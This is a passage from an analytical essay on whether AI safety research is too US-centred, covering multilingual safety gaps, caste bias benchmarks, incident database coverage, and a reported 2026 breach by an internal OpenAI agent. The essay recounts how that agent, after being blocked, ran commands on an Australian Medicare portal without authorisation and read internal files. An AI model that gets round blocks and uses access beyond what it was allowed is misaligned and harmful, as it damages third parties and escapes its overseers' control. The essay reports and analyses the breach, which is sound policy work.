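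Researchers found hate speech data by native writers in both Hausa and Swahili, but none on self-harm or sexual content. If money were the only obstacle, we might expect a little data on every subject. Convenience may explain the pattern better. Almost all of the native material comes from Twitter, where insults are easy to collect, whereas messages from suicidal people are hard to find and raise ethical problems. So the gap doesn't prove that anyone thought self-harm mattered less in northern Nigeria.

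The number of datasets can also mislead. Swahili appears in nine of the audited datasets and French in eight, but a Swahili collection of 101,014 tweets merges and relabels three others. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews of the problem for putting African languages into a single "low-resource" category.

Researchers who write only about English show some signs of cultural blindness. In Yong and colleagues' review, half of the English-only papers never mention which language they studied, while every paper on other languages does. Presumably these researchers assumed that a result in English applied to language models in general.

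AI companies, however, seem to have put off safety work in languages other than English rather than overlooked the need for it. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and testing in several languages for only 5. Companies may have done the work without reporting it, but one that advertises its chatbot in Hindi must be aware of Hindi speakers. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a position paper, observes that safety work outside English often comes later than support for the language and is less extensive.

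Cost alone doesn't justify waiting, at least for open models. Banerjee and colleagues report that adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, improved safety in all ten languages they tested.

### Caste and the limits of American fairness tests

A fairness test written in perfect Hindi can still check for the wrong kind of discrimination. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They concluded that standard methods assume American categories, law and data. Of the 138 papers they checked from the 2019 and 2020 FAccT conferences, only one dealt in depth with a non-Western country, which fits the later *WEIRD FAccTs* finding about whom the field studies.

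Consider a bank that uses AI to approve loans. A common test of fairness, called equal opportunity, asks whether people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

An American engineer checking a bank's decisions for bias might compare Black and white applicants. In India, the comparison should include Muslims and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. But the bank may not record caste or religion, so the engineer would have to guess from unreliable clues. Many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, and skin tone is only weakly related to caste. Even wealth is hard to infer, since owning a motorbike suggests wealth in a village but not in Mumbai.

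The "would repay" part of the formula is no easier to measure. One of the interviewees had studied women who borrowed in the names of male relatives to avoid bias in credit scoring, and then repaid the loans. The bank's records would attribute those repayments to the men. An engineer who used the records to test for gender bias would underestimate how reliably women repay, and could not detect the error from the calculation.

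Other people never enter the data because they are offline. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, and those without it were disproportionately women, rural people and Adivasis (members of India's indigenous tribes). Interviewees also said employment, education and prison statistics by social group were often unavailable to the public. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a report that found little political will to publish social and economic data by caste or religion.

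Indian law also suggests a different goal. India's constitution provides for "reservations", quotas that set aside public positions for historically oppressed groups such as Dalits, who are about 17% of the population. A lender could satisfy the equal opportunity formula and still give Dalits very few loans, because centuries of exclusion have left fewer of them able to repay. A test based on reservations would instead measure their share of the loans.

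The interviews support all three explanations for the neglect of caste. One legal researcher said that "white tech workers do not understand caste", which is a clear example of cultural blindness. But interviewees also described Indian engineers as mostly upper-caste men who had never faced discrimination. If so, an American company that hired more Indians wouldn't necessarily learn to look for caste bias. The missing statistics are a data problem, but they also partly reflect a political judgement about what to publish. Interviewees who have spent decades fighting discrimination are likely to be critical of the industry, so their account of why engineers overlook caste needs to be checked against what the engineers say.

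### New tests for caste bias

Researchers have begun to fill part of this gap. *FairI Tales* (2025) tests fairness in Indian contexts, *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examines caste and religion, and *IndiCASA* (2025) provides a dataset on caste, religion, gender, disability and social class. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a method for reducing caste bias and reports that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, favoured dominant castes and underrepresented marginalised ones.

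*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a question only hints at someone's group and doesn't give enough information for an answer. On a scale where 0 means no bias, open models averaged 0.60 for caste (individual models ranged from 0.49 to 0.71), the highest of any kind of bias tested. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored much lower, at 0.23 and 0.15. When the question did contain the answer, caste bias in the open models fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.

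Caste tests for language models don't need government statistics, because researchers can write their own sentences about imaginary people. Lack of data therefore can't have been the main reason these tests used to be scarce. Inattention, low priority and lack of funding are all more likely reasons.

To find out whether a bank lends to Dalits or a welfare office wrongly stops their payments, researchers need records that show both the real decisions and people's caste. Even an excellent benchmark of what a chatbot writes about Dalits can't answer those questions.

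### Whose accidents get into the databases?

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI so that others can learn from them. The best known, the AI Incident Database, began with more than 1,000 documents from the popular, trade and academic press, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Members of the public can add more. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that they submit media reports almost exclusively in English, and that a single enthusiastic person often supplies most of the reports on an incident.

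In another collection, AIAAIC, the United States accounts for 46.9% of incidents, Britain for 6.5% and China for 5.9%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The American share is about 11 times the country's share of the world's population.

The United States may really have more AI incidents, so its high count doesn't prove that it is over-represented. American companies build about half of the notable models, and a country where police and employers adopted AI early would have more failures to report. China's low count is harder to explain this way. It has about an eighth as many recorded incidents as the United States, despite using AI widely and having more than four times as many people.

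Researchers could estimate how much is missing by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents in Brazil for one year. A team then searches the Brazilian press in Portuguese and finds 60, of which 6 are already in the database. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about

20 × 60 ÷ 6 = 200 incidents

and the database would have caught a tenth of them. These numbers are invented. In practice, dramatic cases would be likelier to appear in both lists, so the true total would probably be higher. Repeating the exercise in the United States would show whether Brazil's coverage was unusually poor.

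*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why small disadvantages could add up to a large bias. Before a harm enters a database, someone has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. If 80% of American cases and 50% of Indonesian cases passed each of these six stages, about 26% of the American cases would enter the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the Indonesian ones. The framework offers no measured rates, but it gives a convincing example in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, no victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the system.

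The case of the Telangana man whom a computer wrongly listed as a car owner is an exception, but it is consistent with this account. It became known internationally because Al Jazeera, which publishes in English, investigated it.

### From databases to priorities

Researchers now use incident data to decide which risks deserve attention. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children to assess what safety benchmarks miss. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclose to American investors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses incident counts in a proposal for insuring AI agents.

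All three papers acknowledge biases in their data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* used three repositories that rely mainly on English-language sources, and warns that its figures aren't global. It also says that sudden, shocking events get reported, while slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, mostly don't. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the databases favour large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that public attention to AI can increase reports even if the number of failures stays the same.

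A benchmark designer who consulted these databases would therefore find many reasons to test for American problems. Better tests would prompt more research and news coverage, which would produce more reports. This loop is plausible, and the three papers show that people use the data in this way, but not that a developer or regulator ever ignored a harm because it was missing from a database.

The gaps in the incident databases owe more to limited resources than to a judgement that a failure in Jakarta matters less than one in Chicago. Volunteers read the languages they know, and monitoring the press in Bengali, Portuguese and Indonesian would require paid staff. Cultural blindness may matter at an earlier stage, when a reviewer has to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm as an AI incident.

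Risk catalogues, which sort possible harms into categories, can have the same blind spot even though they don't record incidents. Mustafa and Wu found that safety benchmarks make limited use of categories drawn from local experience. Local research can find missing categories, as the Saudi study of young people did when it added religious and moral risk to an existing classification.

In their audit, Onuoha and colleagues used six categories based on those of a professional association: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. One of the better Swahili resources, a test that Kenya's AI safety institute helped to build, covers fraud and leaks of personal information by AI agents. It fitted none of the six categories, so they had to discuss it separately. They took this as a reason not to assume that a language with one good safety test is well covered.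 It also shows that the categories can leave out serious risks, such as fraud for someone in Nairobi who lets an AI agent handle her money.

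## Is a US-centred agenda a mistake?

"US-centred" here means that the institutions and funding are mainly American, which is truer of work on catastrophic risk than of AI safety broadly defined. It makes sense for much of the research on the most capable AI systems to take place in the United States, since companies there build most of them. That argument is much weaker for research on what happens when people elsewhere use those systems, and it doesn't apply to decisions about which risks are acceptable.

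### Cultural origin, error and incompleteness

Critics often confuse three claims about the research agenda: that it comes from a particular culture, that it is wrong, and that it is incomplete.

An agenda has a cultural origin if the people who set it would have chosen different questions had they grown up or trained elsewhere. It is wrong if it rests on false beliefs about the risks, or if spending the money on other problems would prevent more harm. It is incomplete if it leaves out problems that deserve study, even if everything on it deserves study too.

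A concern isn't mistaken just because it began in one culture. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Many people in San Francisco study earthquakes partly because the city has them, but their results about how rock breaks are equally true in Istanbul. Similarly, the fear of losing control of AI may owe a lot to web forums in California, but a model may still get around its controls.

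Origin does matter when someone cites researchers' concern as evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much their concern should change our minds:

odds after = odds before × P(they prioritise the risk | it is serious) ÷ P(they prioritise the risk | it is not serious)

Suppose that, because of their culture, Californian researchers had an 80% chance of prioritising loss of control whether or not it was a serious risk. The fraction would then be 80%/80%, or 1, so their concern would neither raise nor lower the odds that the risk is serious. Other evidence, such as how models behave in tests, would count as much as before.

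*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that every effort to prevent harm from AI should be judged on its merits. That standard rules out dismissing research on catastrophe as a Silicon Valley obsession or research on bias as politics.

The claim that the agenda is incomplete is the easiest of the three to support, because the gaps in languages and in tests for caste bias can be measured. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* makes only this claim. It finds significant overlap in what the rival camps want from AI, and proposes research areas that extend safety work. When the budget is fixed, however, calling the agenda incomplete implies that some current spending is a mistake. A foundation that has already committed its money can't pay for safety tests in Hausa without dropping something, so the case for those tests depends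 on showing that its first grant on Hausa would do more good than its last grant on deceptive models. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

### The case for concentration

American companies control access to most of the unreleased models that safety researchers want to study. But their location matters less than their consent. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models in London before their release, so researchers in Nairobi or Canberra could do the same if the companies agreed.

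Some failures would also harm people everywhere, no matter where they began. If engineers at a San Francisco company stop a model from breaking into servers, they also protect servers in Lima, at no cost to Peru. A separate Peruvian team repeating the work would be a useful check on the company, but a hundredth national team would add very little.

Specialisation is efficient too, as an invented example shows. A team in Berkeley can finish a study of deceptive models in three months, or a study of medical advice in Swahili in six. A team in Nairobi, without access to unreleased models, needs twelve months for the first kind of study but only four for the second. A funder can pay for two team-years of work:

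| How the funder spends the money | Studies of deception | Studies of Swahili medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| One year for each team, and both divide their time equally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One year for each team, and each does what it is best at | 4 | 3 |
| Two years for Berkeley, divided equally | 4 | 2 |

Researchers get more done by specialising than by splitting their time, which supports leaving most work on deception to those in Berkeley. But this gain also depends on paying researchers in Nairobi. Efficiency therefore supports dividing the work between countries, and it doesn't justify giving nearly all the money to one place.

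Defenders of the agenda can also answer the objection that it serves American fears. How much people worry about a risk doesn't show how much danger they face, so South Koreans may need the research as much as Americans do. For example, a company in Seoul and a company in Chicago that run the same agent on the same software have the same weaknesses.

### The case against

Most of the people who choose the research questions wouldn't suffer from a bad choice. When a company lets an agent use the open internet during training, the company gets a better agent, but the owner of any website the agent damages pays for the repairs. This can distort the company's priorities even if nobody there is callous, because its accounts reflect delays to training but not damage to other people's websites.

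People also use AI systems in settings the testers never saw. Okolo points out that developers have treated the American bar exam as a standard measure of what language models can do, and would rather see exams from the places where people will use the models, such as Thailand's medical licensing exam. Even that exam would measure only the model's knowledge, so a clinic in Chiang Mai would still need to know whether nurses check the model's answers.

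Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a broader version of this argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They published it in *Science* as Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach places the technology's risks within the larger social and technical systems it belongs to.

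This is a criticism of the field's methods more than its location. The same objection would apply to a laboratory in Shenzhen that tested only the model, but not to one in San Francisco that also studied hospitals. Lazar and Nelson write that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of AI. That is plausible if the approach includes technical work, because a model that never breaks into servers is safer in any institution.

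Others want to keep the field narrow. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who complains that people are confusing the survival of civilisation with how often an image generator draws a car mechanic in a headscarf. He is right that using one name for such different problems makes it hard to say what a safety budget is for. But he picked an example that is easy to mock, whereas a chatbot that fails to recognise an emergency in pregnancy is unsafe in the ordinary sense of the word.

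Researchers with similar backgrounds may also miss the same things. Let *m* be the chance that one team misses a problem, *n* the number of teams, and *c* the share of problems on which the teams all think alike and so either all notice or all miss. Then

P(every team misses it) = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *mⁿ*

If five teams each miss 30% of problems independently (*c* = 0), only about 0.2% of problems are missed by all five. If the teams think alike on half of all problems (*c* = 0.5), that share rises to 15%, and doubling the teams to ten barely changes it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *c* for AI safety. Hiring from more countries would lower *c* only if the new recruits thought differently.

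Finally, people may reasonably reject a rule that they had no part in making, even a sensible one. This applies more to decisions than to findings. People in other countries don't need a vote on how often an agent breaks into servers, which is a matter of fact, but deciding how many break-ins are tolerable for the sake of faster progress involves judging whose interests count. Widening participation is difficult too, because somebody has to choose the participants. A workshop summary from Stanford Ethics in Society says that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a lot that researchers don't, but it also says that their precise role is an open question.

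### The decolonial critique

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) traces these problems to "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where it faced less risk than in Britain or the United States.

They propose that engineers examine the assumptions behind their own methods, that people at the centre of the field learn from those at its edges (which they call "reverse tutelage"), and that communities renew the emotional and political ties that let them act together.

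The theory explains well who is harmed by experiments. It can't show by itself that any particular estimate of risk is false, and neither can the fact that an estimate came from Californian forums. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind in London and Png was at Oxford, two of the places where the AI safety community formed, so if an idea's origin were enough to discredit it, their ideas would be discredited too.

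### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Both cases can be tested against an accident in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the accident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that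 the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

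| What was happening | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| The warning was moving through the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

### Is loss of control a local worry?

The breach was a loss of control in an everyday sense. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying that the agent met blocks and found a way around them. It also quotes OpenAI saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to escape human control permanently, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of human extinction.

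The incident is stronger evidence that the problem crosses borders. Nobody in Australia had bought or installed the agent. It got into a foreign government's server while answering a question during training at an American company. A country therefore can't avoid this risk by being slow to adopt AI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

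Public opinion was no guide to the danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* cites an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Their concern was not about this breach, which the public first heard of on 24 September. The agent got in because the server had a flaw, and would have got into an equally flawed server in a country where hardly anyone worried about AI.

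About ten months before the breach, at least one Australian group urged the government to address the risks of AI. The charity Good Ancestors did so in *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission on the country's cyber security strategy. Good Ancestors works to improve humanity's long-term future, a cause that developed largely in Oxford and California. Its concern about AI was partly imported but turned out to be relevant in Canberra, as one should expect if where a concern comes from is separate from whether it is sound.

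The case also supports Lazar and Nelson, because the agent's behaviour was only part of what went wrong. The portal was an old system, and the agency checked its inbox for security tips once a day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that his company hadn't gone straight to ministers because people had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he called this a mistake. Testing the model would not have revealed that mistake.

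A shortage of Australians at OpenAI seems unlikely to have caused the delay. Guessing that a government wants to hear about a break-in takes no knowledge of Australia, and Kwon's explanation, that the company wanted more facts first, could have applied to an American victim. The decolonial critique also fits only partly. Australians became unwitting participants in a foreign company's experiment, but Hugging Face, an American firm that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, was an unwitting participant too, so the important difference in power was between the developer and everyone else.

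### Who gets to investigate?

Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Kwon agreed at the October hearing that it might otherwise never have become known. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade report from November, notes that companies can still decide whether to disclose such incidents.

OpenAI also holds most of the evidence. Information Age reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips, which costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the search would use up the British AI Security Institute's annual budget of about £50 million in four to five months. Few governments could repeat it even if OpenAI handed over the data. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched its own records and found no breaches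 of Australian government systems, but outsiders cannot check that either.

The Australian government's first account shows the effect of this dependence. On 24 September, ministers said that the agent's visits to three other public websites appeared to be entirely normal. Four days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised because the company's models had accessed more than one Australian government website without authorisation. By 6 October, the company had confirmed incidents at five or more.

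Australia did investigate its own part in the affair. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the agencies that ran a rapid review, including the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which had missed the breach. The government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the findings, so Australians can't check its investigation, just as they can't check OpenAI's. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

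Local experts don't help much if nobody consults them in time. After the hearing, Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, wrote that the committee should have asked OpenAI harder questions. In *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, Brookes (2026) describes a senator demanding to know why Walsh hadn't supplied the questions.

In November, Albanese announced a new regulator, compulsory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes his aim of shaping AI "in Australia's interest". The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome a duty to report.

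A reporting deadline would shorten the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the hack and said nothing, but not the 54 days before that, when it hadn't yet noticed. Kwon says OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, and that it told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Australia's evaluators would need access to the company's training runs to verify that the monitoring works. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an unreleased model, so evaluating only the models that companies sell in Australia would have missed it.
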